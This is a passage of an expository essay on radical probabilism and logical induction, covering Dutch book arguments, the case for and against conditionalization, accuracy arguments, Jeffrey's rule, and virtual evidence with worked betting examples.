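# Radical probabilism and logical induction: rational belief change without conditioning

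## Degrees of belief, bets and conditionalization

Radical probabilism is a theory of how a rational person's degrees of belief may change. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed it in opposition to the standard Bayesian view that a rational person changes their beliefs only by learning some proposition for certain and adjusting all their other beliefs to it by a fixed rule called conditionalization. Logical induction, a mathematical theory from 2016, starts instead from the beliefs of a reasoner who has not had time to think everything through, and arrives at a similar position.

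A woman tosses a coin and covers it with her hand. She is exactly as confident of heads as of tails until she lifts her hand, sees heads, and becomes all but certain of heads. Later she wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. She again starts at even odds, works out the digit, and becomes all but certain of the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses an unseen coin toss and this same digit to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. She had to look at the coin to find out how it had landed, but she could work out the digit by thinking alone, because its value follows from the definition of pi, which she already knew. She clearly learned a new fact when she saw the coin, but it is much less clear what new fact she learned when she worked out the digit. Uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

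The standard view handles the coin well, and most of its vocabulary comes from cases like it.

### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti linked credences to betting. A person's credence in a proposition is the price, in dollars, at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a contract that pays one dollar if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Somebody with credence 0.3 in rain tomorrow regards 30 cents as the fair price for a contract that pays one dollar if it rains.

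Prices of this kind can be inconsistent with one another. Brian Skyrms, in *Coherence* (1987), gives the example of a bookie who deals in contracts on a horse race, each of which pays a pound of gold. He values a contract on Stewball at one ounce, a contract on Molly at one ounce, and a contract that pays if either horse wins at four ounces. A bettor buys the two single contracts from him for two ounces and sells him the third for four, which leaves her two ounces ahead whichever horse wins. If Stewball or Molly wins, she collects a pound on one contract and owes a pound on the contract she sold. If another horse wins, nobody owes anything. Philosophers call such a package a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. With twelve troy ounces to the pound, the bookie's credences are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/3, and the third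 should be 1/6.

De Finetti showed that anyone who wants to be safe from Dutch books must have credences that obey the laws of probability:

1. No credence is below zero.
2. A tautology has credence one.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

A person's credences at a given time are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The converse Dutch book theorem shows that nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent credences at a single time.

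What this proves about belief is disputed. Several critics point out that most people will never meet a bettor clever enough to exploit them. A bookie might even profit from incoherent odds if he knew that his only customer would always trade the wrong way round and give him the sure gain. Skyrms answers with a reading of the argument that he finds in Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who connected belief and betting before de Finetti did. For Ramsey, the cunning bettor only dramatizes a kind of inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone profits from it. Holding the Stewball and Molly contracts together is the same as holding the contract on either horse, so a bookie who prices the pair at two ounces and the "either" contract at four has given one thing two values because it was described in two ways.

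A more technical complaint is that values do not always add. A bet that pays a sow and a boar may be worth more than a bet that pays the sow plus a bet that pays the boar, and a hundred pounds of gold may be worth less to a rich man than a hundred times the value of one pound. Skyrms replies that the argument should measure payoffs in utility, which already allows for such effects, so that payoffs add by definition. A critic could still reject the premise that swapping a bet for another of equal expected value leaves the value of the whole package unchanged. Skyrms finds it hard to see how anyone would attack this premise, and he concludes that a serious critic has to challenge utility theory itself. Jeffrey accepts all of this. Radical probabilism requires degrees of belief to be coherent at any one time, and it disagrees with the standard view only about how they should change over time.

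### Conditional credence and the rule for learning

Suppose that on the evening before a race a bettor has the following credences about the weather and about Stewball:

| | Stewball wins | Stewball loses |
|---|---|---|
| Track is wet | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Track is dry | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence that Stewball wins is 0.3, and her credence that the track will be wet is 0.4. She also has a view about how Stewball will do *if* the track is wet. This is a conditional credence, and the ratio formula fixes it:

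P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero.

Here H is the proposition that Stewball wins, E is the proposition that the track is wet, and the answer is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5.

De Finetti gave a betting argument for this formula too, using a bet that the parties call off if the condition fails. The bettor pays *x* dollars. If the track is wet, she receives one dollar if Stewball wins and nothing if he loses. If the track is dry, she gets her *x* dollars back. She could get the same payoffs by buying two ordinary contracts, one that pays a dollar if the track is wet and Stewball wins, and one that pays *x* dollars if the track is dry. By her credences, the first is worth 0.2 dollars and the second 0.6*x* dollars. The price of the bet must therefore satisfy *x* = 0.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives *x* = 0.5. At any other price, she would be putting two values on the same arrangement,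 as the bookie did with his horses.

In the morning she looks out and sees that the track is wet. Conditionalization is the rule that on learning E for certain, the new credence in H is the old credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E).

Her credence in Stewball therefore goes from 0.3 to 0.5. In the table, she crosses out the row for a dry track and multiplies the remaining row by 2.5 so that it sums to one. The two entries in that row were equal before and still are. She has learned that the track is wet, but she has not changed her opinion about Stewball's chances on a wet track.

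The rule is easy to confuse with Bayes' theorem, which is the ratio formula rearranged:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Her evening credence in a wet track given a Stewball win is 2/3, and 2/3 × 0.3 / 0.4 is again 0.5. Every term in the theorem is a credence she holds in the evening, so the theorem would be true of her even if she never saw the race or learned anything about the track.

### A law for one time and a rule for change

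In 1967, the philosopher of science Ian Hacking emphasized that the ratio formula relates credences a person holds at the same time, while conditionalization relates her credences at different times. As Skyrms reports, Hacking called conditionalization the "dynamic assumption" of personalism, the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, and argued that no argument from coherence could support this assumption.

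The bettor's case shows why he thought so. Suppose she sees the wet track and her credence in Stewball winning jumps to 0.9 instead of 0.5. Her evening credences were coherent, and so are her morning credences, which are 1 for a wet track, 0.9 for a win and 0.1 for a loss. No set of bets made entirely at her evening prices, or entirely at her morning prices, is certain to lose. She priced the called-off bet at 0.5 in the evening, but the three laws do not require her morning price for a win to match it.

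Ramsey and de Finetti both endorsed conditionalization. Ramsey thought it obvious, and de Finetti wrote that experience works "always and only" in this way, but Skyrms finds no explicit coherence argument for it in either of them. Henry Kyburg, a critic of the whole approach, concluded in 1978 that on the subjective theory the history of a person's beliefs has no bearing on whether they are rational now. Textbook treatments also separate conditional probability from conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines conditional probability by the ratio, remarks that the definition by itself has little significance for the theory of knowledge, and then adds conditionalization as a further assumption. But there is a betting argument for conditionalization, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller reported in 1973. It uses bets placed at two different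 times, and how much it proves depends on what the bettor's opponent is allowed to know.

### What the standard view assumes

Jeffrey's name for the view that he opposed was "dogmatic probabilism". Abram Demski, in an essay that he posted on the internet forum LessWrong in August 2020, broke it down into five assumptions. In the terms used so far they are these:

1. A rational agent has credences, which may differ from one time to the next.
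2. At any one time those credences obey the laws of probability.
3. The agent's reasons for changing them consist entirely of observations, that is, of propositions that the agent learns.
4. Once the agent has learned such a proposition, its credence is one.
5. Learning a proposition leaves credences conditional on that proposition as they were.

The last of these is rigidity. The bettor respected it when she kept the two entries in the wet row equal, and violated it when she jumped to 0.9.

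Conditionalization follows from the list in two steps. When the agent learns E, the new credence in E is one by the fourth assumption, so the new credence in any H equals the new credence in H given E. By rigidity, the new credence in H given E equals the old one, so the new credence in H equals the old credence in H given E, as conditionalization requires. This shows that conditionalization is the right response to learning a proposition for certain. The third assumption adds that there are no other good reasons for changing one's mind.

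Radical probabilism keeps the first two assumptions and drops the other three, though it still permits what those three describe. In Jeffrey's view, somebody who becomes certain that the track is wet and conditionalizes has done nothing wrong, and in that sense his theory generalizes the standard one. But he denies that a rational person must always change her mind in this way. LessWrong's *Radical Probabilism* page likewise identifies the link between conditional probability and updating as the point where the theory departs from other forms of Bayesianism.

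The word "dogmatic" fits the fourth assumption best. If a person's credence in E is one, her credence in E given F is also one, for every F to which she gives positive credence. So a conditionalizer who has become certain that the track is wet can never become less certain of it, even if she learns that a stable lad has been washing the window. Jeffrey thought perception seldom makes people certain in this way, and his best-known technical proposal, Jeffrey's rule, covers experiences that make a proposition more probable without making it certain.

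The case of the woman who worked out a digit of pi is a problem for the third assumption. She changed her mind for a good reason, but that reason was a calculation. Demski writes that he can hardly imagine taking an interest in radical probabilism without such cases, and he is surprised that Jeffrey came to it without them.

### Who proposed what

Jeffrey set out his rule for uncertain evidence in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He named *Radical probabilism (prospectus for a user's manual)* (1992) after the wider philosophy, and his last book was *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* (2004). Skyrms did much of the work on what coherence requires when beliefs change. In his 1987 paper, he surveys betting arguments for both conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule, and calls the view that every observation makes some proposition certain "at best extremely dubious".

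Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor wrote *Logical Induction* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wanted to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They read credences as prices, as de Finetti did, but weaken his ban on Dutch books. They require only that no efficiently computable trading strategy make unlimited profits from the prices while risking no more than a limited loss. Their reasoner can therefore be somewhat incoherent at any given moment, so long as it becomes coherent in the limit, and this departs even from the second assumption on Demski's list. In 2020, Demski connected the two lines of work by presenting logical induction as one specific way of filling in Jeffrey's theory, with an algorithm where Jeffrey had offered none.

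If probabilities are subjective and there is no general rule for changing them, it is hard to see how one change of mind could be better than another. In *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2006), an essay in memory of Jeffrey, Lyle Zynda says that one of the main challenges to Jeffrey's view is the tension between treating probabilities as subjective and treating some judgments as better than others. He argues that a radical probabilist can meet this challenge. Whether one can depends on what makes a change of belief rational when conditionalization is no longer the general rule.

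## The betting argument for conditionalization

Lewis's betting argument applies to changes in credence, which Hacking thought coherence could not govern. In it, a bookmaker trades with the same person twice, once before the evidence comes in and once after. Lewis's own version, *Why conditionalize?*, was not published until 1999, 26 years after Teller reported the argument.

### The bets

On another evening, the same bettor thinks the track is as likely to be wet as dry, so her credence in E, that the track is wet, is 0.5. Her credence in H, that Stewball wins, is 0.8 given E. By conditionalization, she should move to 0.8 in H if she sees in the morning that the track is wet, but she plans to move to 0.6 and has told people so.

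In the evening the bookmaker sells her two bets. The first costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if Stewball wins, but it is called off and her money refunded if the track is dry. The second costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if the track is wet. If the track is wet, the bookmaker buys back the first bet in the morning for 60 cents.

Each price is fair by her credences at the time of the trade. Eighty cents is her conditional credence in a win, ten cents is half of twenty, and by the morning she will think that a dollar bet on Stewball is worth 60 cents. Yet she loses ten cents whatever happens:

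| | Track is dry | Track is wet |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Stewball, bought in the evening | 0 | −0.80 |
| Ticket on a wet track | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Bet on Stewball, sold in the morning | no trade | +0.60 |
| Her total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The result of the race makes no difference, because she no longer holds the bet when the horses run. On a wet track she buys at 80 cents and sells at 60. That would not be a Dutch book by itself, since on a dry track she would lose nothing, and the purpose of the ticket is to spread the loss evenly over both kinds of weather. If she plans to move to a credence *q* that is below P(H | E), the general formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* puts her loss at

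[P(H | E) − *q*] × P(E),

which here is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. If she plans to move too high, say to 0.9, the bookmaker reverses the bet on Stewball. She sells it to him for 80 cents in the evening and buys it back for 90 in the morning, and a five-cent ticket that pays ten cents on a wet track leaves her five cents down in either case. The loss disappears only if she plans to move to 0.8.

This argument supports conditionalizing only if conditionalizers can't be exploited in the same way, and Skyrms proved in 1987 that they can't. Jonathan Weisberg explains why in *Varieties of Bayesianism*. Any bet that a conditionalizer will consider fair in the morning, after learning E, is one she already considers fair the evening before, provided the bet is called off if E is false. The bookmaker therefore gains nothing by waiting until morning, and nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent credences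 with bets all placed that evening.

### What the bookmaker has to know

Like the argument about a single time, this one assumes that the bettor's credences are her prices and that she is willing to trade at them. Its other premises are new.

The argument requires her to find out whether the track is wet. If it is wet but she oversleeps, she never moves to 0.6 and never sells her bet, so she comes out 30 cents ahead if Stewball wins. More generally, the bookmaker needs a list of the things she might learn, and she must learn exactly one of them. According to the PhilArchive abstract of J. Dmitri Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019), the theorems behind these arguments require "non-trivial assumptions" about which evidence the agent might acquire.

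The argument must also treat the evening's trades and the morning's trade as a single package, so that an overall loss counts against her even though she thought each trade fair when she agreed to it. The premise that radical probabilists dispute is that the bookmaker knows in the evening what she will do in the morning.

A bookmaker who knew the result of the race could take money from anyone, and his profit would not show whether his customer was rational. Weisberg therefore stresses that the bookmaker must commit in advance to what he will offer in each eventuality, so that he uses no information the bettor lacks. Lewis's bookmaker meets this condition because the bettor knows her own plan.

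Now suppose that she has no plan, and her impression of the track when she sees it will settle what she thinks of Stewball's chances. In the evening she expects that if the track is wet, her credence that Stewball will win will move to either 0.6 or 0.9. She thinks 0.9 is twice as likely, so the average is 0.8. The bookmaker makes the same evening trades as before. He still gains ten cents if the track is dry, or if it is wet and she moves to 0.6. But if she moves to 0.9, he must either buy back for 90 cents the bet he sold for 80, which leaves him 20 cents down overall, or leave the bet with her and hope that Stewball loses. If he always buys it back, his expected gain by her evening credences is zero. He could be sure of a profit only if he knew which way she would move, and she does not know that herself.

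The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Bas van Fraassen, who argued in 1989 that the bookmaker has no sure way to profit from a departure from conditionalization unless the agent commits in advance to departing in a particular way. Lewis's bets therefore support only a rule about plans. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, likewise concludes that an agent ought to *plan* to update by conditioning on new evidence.

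She does not have to be certain that she will follow the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in some cases the bookmaker can use a side bet to cover the risk that she won't. Suppose she is only 90 percent sure that she would move to 0.6 on seeing a wet track. The bookmaker can specify that the bet on Stewball is off, and the ticket pays nothing, unless the track is wet *and* she moves to 0.6. Her credence in that combination is 0.45, so the ticket costs nine cents, and she loses nine cents whatever happens.

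This assumes that she would still pay 80 cents for the bet on Stewball on the condition that she moves to 0.6, which means she doesn't treat her own move as evidence about the race. The bettor without a plan can avoid the loss if she thinks she would move to 0.6 only because something about the track had given her good reason to. She would then pay 60 cents for the bet on that condition, and the bookmaker could not profit from buying it back at the same price. The principle of reflection addresses the separate question of whether people ought to trust their later opinions in this way.

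In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock argued that a bettor's rationality does depend on what a bookmaker has to know, at least when she may forget her earlier bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, on the grounds that a person whose credences break the laws of probability because she has missed some complicated logical truth is inconsistent even if no bookmaker has noticed that truth either. On this view, her credences are shown to be defective if they alone determine a set of bets on which she is sure to lose. Radical probabilists can accept that and restate their point without mentioning the bookmaker's knowledge, by saying that if the bettor has no plan, her evening credences may not determine any such set of bets.

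### Must a rational person have a plan?

One can thus be safe from Lewis's bookmaker either by planning to conditionalize or by having no plan and not distrusting the changes one expects. The betting argument supplies no other reason to call the second option irrational, though such a reason would help the standard view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the argument does not establish that anyone must have a definite credence about how her beliefs will shift. The entry still holds that the conditionalizer is better off, because a person who stays consistent only by refusing to have a rule has a poorer system of beliefs.

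This seems right for wet tracks and horses. The bettor can list what she might see from her window, and she would be a poor judge of racing if she had no idea what to make of a wet track. But such a plan requires a list of possible evidence, and often nobody can write one. A physicist cannot decide tonight how she will respond to a theory that a colleague will explain to her tomorrow if neither of them has thought of it yet. It would be strange to call her irrational for lacking a plan she has no way to state.

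A bad plan may be a milder fault than incoherence. In the evening, the bettor's credence in Stewball given a wet track is 0.8, but she plans for it to be 0.6 later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that these credences do not contradict each other in the way the bookie's prices for Stewball and Molly did, because she holds one now and will hold the other later. The entry therefore describes a tension in adopting such a plan but does not call it strictly irrational, since announcing a deviant rule would be sensible in some cases, such as when there is a large enough prize for doing so.

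### Christensen's married couple

David Christensen doubts that a loss spread over time shows any irrationality. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), he imagines that he is shopping with his wife. His credence in rain is 25 percent and hers is 50. A bookie stakes one dollar against Christensen's three that it will rain, then two dollars against his wife's two that it will not. Each of them thinks their own bet is fair. If it rains, the bookie wins three dollars from Christensen and pays the wife two. If it stays dry, the bookie pays Christensen one dollar and wins two from the wife. Either way, the bookie makes a dollar from the couple.

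A bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit by betting with a husband and wife who have different credences about the weather, but this does not show that spouses must agree. Christensen infers that a guaranteed loss is not a sign of irrationality when the bets come from different sets of credences. The bettor's evening and morning credences are also different sets, and the bookmaker exploits the difference in the same way. Weisberg argues that there is no single point of view from which all of the bets look fair, so it is unclear whose mistake the loss reveals.

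Darrell Rowbottom replied in 2013 that the couple can be criticized. Since they share their money and can talk to each other, it would hardly be rational for them to keep making bets that lose joint funds whatever happens. He says that he consults his own wife before he "bets" a significant sum of their money on an investment. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, mostly agree with Rowbottom but also draw on Christensen. They argue that there is rational pressure towards coherence wherever a group shares an aim and can coordinate to pursue it, whether its members are different people or one person at different times.

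A couple shopping for dinner can waste money by disagreeing about the weather, even without a bookie. If she expects sun and buys a picnic while he expects rain and buys a roast, they will eat only one of the meals. They should therefore settle on a common view of the weather. They are free to disagree when nothing they are doing together depends on the rain.

Successive stages of a person's life usually have much in common and can coordinate through memory and intention, so people usually have strong reason to conditionalize. But Easwaran and Stern give the example of Saul, who sets out for Damascus with one set of aims and acquires another on the road. He may see his earlier self as a competitor and have no reason to coordinate his beliefs with that self's. People who lose their memories may be unable to coordinate with their earlier selves. On this account, most people have good reason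 to conditionalize most of the time, but conditionalization is not a universal law of rationality.

Christensen's comparison is most convincing for changes of mind that nobody planned. The husband need not know what odds his wife will accept until she bets. But a bettor who has announced a plan already knows, when she pays 80 cents for the bet on Stewball, that she will sell it for 60 if the track is wet. She knows both prices at the same time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly counts a person's updating plans as part of her system of credences. The betting argument therefore keeps some force against deviant plans, but Christensen gives a further reason to doubt that it has any against unplanned changes.

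### An argument from accuracy

Some philosophers prefer not to justify a rule about belief by appealing to betting outcomes. They start from the idea that credences are better the closer they are to the truth. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) gave the main argument of this kind for conditionalization.

To see how it works, one needs a measure of inaccuracy. A common choice is the Brier score, which for a single proposition is the square of the distance between the credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. Someone with credence 0.6 in a Stewball win scores 0.16 if he wins and 0.36 if he loses, and lower scores are better. In the evening, the bettor can work out how well she expects to do on a wet track if she plans to move to *q*:

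0.8 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.2 × *q*² = 0.16 + (*q* − 0.8)².

The right-hand side is smallest when *q* is 0.8, the credence she would reach by conditionalizing. On a wet track, a plan to move to 0.6 has an expected score of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for conditionalizing. She can do the same calculation for a dry track, replacing 0.8 with her credence in H given a dry track. Since she will see exactly one of the two, the best overall plan combines the best response to each, which is to conditionalize on whichever she sees. The same result holds for the Brier score and any other reasonable measure on which a coherent person always expects her own credences to be more accurate than any particular alternative.

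This argument has no bookmaker, so nobody has to know anything about the bettor. But it too applies only to plans. In the evening she compares policies that assign a new set of credences to each item on a known list of possible evidence, and she averages over the list using her credences at that time. She cannot take this average if she cannot write the list.

The argument also gives her no reason to keep to the plan in the morning. Suppose that she planned to conditionalize and saw the wet track, but her credence became 0.6 instead of the planned 0.8. By her new credences, 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24 and 0.8 has an expected score of 0.28, so she expects to be more accurate if she stays at 0.6. Easwaran and Stern call the norm that Greaves and Wallace defend "pseudo-diachronic", because it requires only that a person at one time plan to conditionalize and doesn't constrain how her earlier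 and later credences relate.

R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew (2020) offer an accuracy argument that spans both times. They add up the accuracy of a person's earlier and later credences and show that anyone who plans to depart from conditionalization could have chosen an alternative with a better total. This is a stronger claim than Greaves and Wallace's, but it is again vulnerable to Christensen's objection, because the accuracy of two people can also be added up. Easwaran and Stern describe two rival paleontologists who disagree about which end of a fossil reptile the head belongs on, each 80 percent confident of a different end. On the Brier score, their total inaccuracy for either proposition is 0.68 whoever is right, and it would be 0.50 if they both moved to 50 percent. Compromising would be certain to improve their combined accuracy, but as competitors they have no reason to care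 about it. Anyone who uses the total for a single person has to explain why that person should care about the accuracy of her past and future selves when the rivals may ignore each other's. Greaves and Wallace avoid this problem because they judge everything from the evening.

### The Bayesian's rejoinder

A defender of the standard view can grant that both arguments concern plans and still think that radical probabilism has gained very little. A theory of rational belief should provide guidance on how to change one's mind. Once someone writes that guidance down as a rule, the bettor and the bookmaker can both read it beforehand. The bettor then has a plan, because she knows what she will come to believe in response to each thing she might learn. If the plan ever departs from conditionalization when she learns something for certain, Lewis's bookmaker can take her money.

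Leaving the rule unwritten does not seem to help either. Something in the bettor's head presumably settles how she will respond to a wet track, even if she has never put it into words. On this view, an unplanned change of mind follows a rule she has not yet stated, and radical probabilists can keep their freedom only by not looking for it. This reply is strong for evidence like a wet track, where she can work out in the evening what any simple rule would have her believe. Unfinished calculations, like the one for the digit of pi, are a harder test for it.

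## Uncertain evidence: Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence

When the bettor looked out of her window, she became certain that the track was wet. Jeffrey thought that perception is usually less decisive. In an example from *The Logic of Decision*, a man inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight and gets the impression that it is green, though he concedes that it might be blue or even, very improbably, violet. His credences change like this:

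| | Before looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 |

He has learned something about the cloth, but he can't conditionalize on its colour because he isn't certain what it is. A defender of the standard view will reply that he should conditionalize on how the cloth *looked*, since he is certain of that. Jeffrey doubted that anyone has a proposition that captures "the precise quality" of a visual experience. He thought the best available description of what the man learned was the list of his new credences in green, blue and violet.

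This list alone does not determine the man's other beliefs. Suppose he is a draper who wants to know whether he will sell the cloth tomorrow. Jeffrey's rule gives his new credence in a sale.

### From rigidity to the rule

Take any proposition A. However the draper's credences change, they should still obey the laws of probability afterwards, so his new credence in H must satisfy

P_new(H) = P_new(H | A) × P_new(A) + P_new(H | not-A) × P_new(not-A).

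Nothing in this formula refers to his old credences. If the change is rigid, his credences given A and given not-A are the same as before, and he can put the old ones in place of the new:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | A) × P_new(A) + P_old(H | not-A) × P_new(not-A).

The same reasoning works for a longer list of possibilities, provided that exactly one of them is true. Such a list is a partition, and its members are its cells. For a partition E₁, …, Eₙ, Jeffrey's rule is

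P_new(H) = P_old(H | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + … + P_old(H | Eₙ) × P_new(Eₙ).

Suppose the draper thinks he has a 0.2 chance of selling the cloth if it is green, 0.4 if it is blue and 0.6 if it is violet. Before he looks, his credence in a sale is 0.42. Afterwards, it is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.27. If he had become certain that the cloth was green, the blue and violet terms would have been zero, leaving only P_old(H | green). Conditionalization is therefore the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which the probability of one cell goes to 1. Jeffrey points out in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that a person's new credences come from conditionalizing on E if and only if certainty and rigidity both hold.

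The result depends on the choice of partition. If the draper used only the two cells "green" and "not green", the rule would put his credence in a sale at about 0.29. That would be a mistake, because looking at the cloth also changed his relative credences in blue and violet. He used to think blue slightly less likely than violet, and he now thinks it five times as likely. Rigidity therefore fails for "not green", but it can hold for each of the three colours.

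In some cases, symmetry guarantees rigidity. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell 1982) describes a series of three trials, each with two possible results. Someone who thinks that the order of the results carries no information will regard all three orders as equally likely, given that exactly one trial succeeds. Suppose she then hears a rumour about the success rate and changes her mind about how many successes to expect. If she still thinks the order carries no information, her credences about the order, given the number of successes, can't have changed. She can therefore apply Jeffrey's rule to a partition by number of successes.

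### Bets on a change without certainty

Brad Armendt examined the betting case for Jeffrey's rule in 1980, and Skyrms returned to it in 1987. A simple argument of this kind adapts Lewis's bets. The draper's credence in a sale, given that the cloth is green, is 0.2. Suppose he plans to look at the cloth by candlelight and come away with that conditional credence at 0.4. Before he looks, he sells the bookmaker a bet for 20 cents. It pays a dollar if the cloth sells, and the price is refunded if the cloth isn't green. He also pays six cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if the cloth is green. After he looks, he buys the bet back for 40 cents. He loses six cents whatever the cloth's color. If it is green, he loses 20 cents on the bet and gains 14 on the ticket. If it isn't, both parties refund the bet and he loses the price of the ticket.

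The bookmaker does not have to know how confident the draper will become that the cloth is green, so the argument does not limit how much that confidence can change. The draper must trade conditional bets while he is still unsure of the colour, and someone must eventually check the cloth in daylight to determine which bets stand. Like Lewis's original argument, this one applies only to planned changes. Someone who knows how he will respond to uncertain evidence should plan to respond rigidly.

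### Why the order matters

If a person conditionalizes on two propositions in turn, the order makes no difference, because he ends up with his old credences given both. Jeffrey's rule does not work like this. Let A and B be two propositions that tend to go together, and suppose that somebody first sets B to 0.6 and then sets A to 0.6:

| | Both true | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
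| At the start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| After setting B to 0.6 | 0.480 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.320 |
| After then setting A to 0.6 | 0.514 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.291 |

His credence in B is now about 0.623, and his credence in A is 0.6. If he had started with A, the two numbers would have been swapped.

A and B both started at 0.5. When he raised B to 0.6, A rose to 0.56 because the two propositions were connected. Setting A to 0.6 then required only a small change, which affected B less than the first change had affected A. Diaconis and Zabell proved that the order makes no difference exactly when a Jeffrey update on either partition would leave the starting credences in the other partition's cells unchanged. That condition fails here because changing B also changed A.

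Some philosophers have taken this as an objection to Jeffrey's rule, because learning the same things in a different order should not change the conclusion. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, accepts that principle but thinks the objection also relies on a "profoundly mistaken" one, that learning the same thing should lead to the same new credence whatever the starting credence. Rudolf Carnap had already identified this mistake in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A new credence of 0.6 in A reflects everything the person knows about A, including what he knew before. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 takes more evidence than moving from 0.56 to 0.6, so the two sequences in the example do not contain the same learning in a different order.

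Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, gives a more familiar case. A lecturer expecting a student's essay finds an unsigned one in his pigeonhole, in handwriting he knows, and is 90 percent sure it is hers. His credence drops to 30 percent when he finds a message she left the day before, warning that she might not be able to bring it for a couple of days. If he had read the message first, he might have gone down to 10 percent and then up to 30 when he found the essay. Nobody would expect the reversed order to leave him at 30 percent after the message and 90 after the essay. The same discovery leads to different credences depending on what he already believes, so Bradley does not count it as a fault that the result of Jeffrey's rule depends on the order in which the numbers are applied.

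### Virtual evidence

A likelihood ratio is a useful measure of what somebody learned because it leaves out what he believed beforehand. If an experience is three times as likely when A is true as when A is false, it multiplies the odds on A by three, whatever they were. Virtual evidence is an update given only by such a ratio, with no proposition in the person's language that states what he learned. The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred this method to Jeffrey's rule in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Each update is easy to calculate by multiplying the old credence in each possibility by its likelihood, then scaling the results so that they sum to one.

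In the example with A and B, virtual evidence of 3 to 2 for B raises B from 0.5 to 0.6, as before. But virtual evidence of 3 to 2 for A then multiplies the current odds on A by 1.5, instead of fixing A at 0.6. Together, the two steps multiply the weight for "both true" by nine, the weights for "only A" and "only B" by six, and the weight for "neither" by four. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.5625, 0.09375, 0.09375 and 0.25, so his credences in A and B are both about 0.656. Reversing the order of the steps gives the same result.

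Bradley's figures fit this pattern if the lecturer is 70 percent sure at the start, or odds of 7 to 3. Finding the essay multiplies the odds by 27/7, and reading the message divides them by 21. His confidence goes from 70 percent to 90 and then to 30 if he finds the essay first, or to 10 and then to 30 if he reads the message first.

In 1978, the philosopher Hartry Field became the first to rewrite Jeffrey's rule in terms of ratios of new odds to old. Wagner reports that updating in either order must give the same final credences if both orders involve the same ratios, and that under mild conditions no other way of matching the steps guarantees this. Jeffrey mistakenly tried to measure what a person learns by the ratio of new *probability* to old, which cannot work in general because a credence above one half cannot be doubled. When Wagner applies this method to an example from Jeffrey's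 paper, the intermediate credences add up to slightly more than one. Jeffrey found the remedy when he learned of the error but never published it.

Daniel Garber objected to Field's version in 1980. Field treated the ratio as the effect of a sensory stimulus, so a person who repeated the same experience would have to multiply by the same ratio each time. After ten identical glances, each with a ratio of 3 to 2, someone who started at even odds would be 98 percent sure that the cloth was green, despite learning nothing after the first glance. This is a serious objection to tying the ratio to the stimulus, but it does not affect Wagner's reading, on which the ratio measures only new learning and a second glance that adds nothing has a ratio of one.

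Pearl's burglar alarm example shows how easily people confuse a likelihood ratio with a new credence. Suppose that burglars break into a house on one night in a hundred, and that the alarm goes off in 90 percent of burglaries and on 1 percent of other nights. The owner, who is away, gets a call from a neighbour who thinks she heard the alarm but isn't sure. If the call is four times as likely when the alarm has gone off as when it hasn't, virtual evidence of 4 to 1 raises his credence in the alarm from about 2 percent to 7 percent, and his credence in a burglary from 1 percent to 3.5 percent. If he instead took 4 to 1 to mean 80 percent and used Jeffrey's rule with that as his new credence in the alarm, his credence in a burglary would rise to 38 percent. He would have applied the rule correctly, but to the wrong credence, because 80 percent ignores how rarely the alarm goes off.

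Virtual evidence is a convenient way to combine expert opinions. A collector who thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that a painting is genuine consults a chemist and an art historian. The chemist finds pigments that are four times as likely in a genuine work as in a forgery, while the historian sees brushwork that is half as likely in a genuine work. The collector multiplies the two ratios to get 2 to 1, which raises his odds to 6 to 1. He can do this without understanding how the chemist analyzed the pigments. But if each expert had given him an overall probability that the painting was genuine, he could not have combined the two figures without knowing what each expert believed before examining it.

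Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, given the truth about the painting, the experts' findings are independent of each other and of what the collector already knew. If both experts had relied on the same auction catalogue, he would count it twice. Similarly, a friend who had already reached the same opinion for her own reasons gives him new evidence, while a friend he has just persuaded gives him little more than a check on his argument. Pearl thought that people can judge this kind of independence more easily than rigidity.

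### Conditionalization in a larger space

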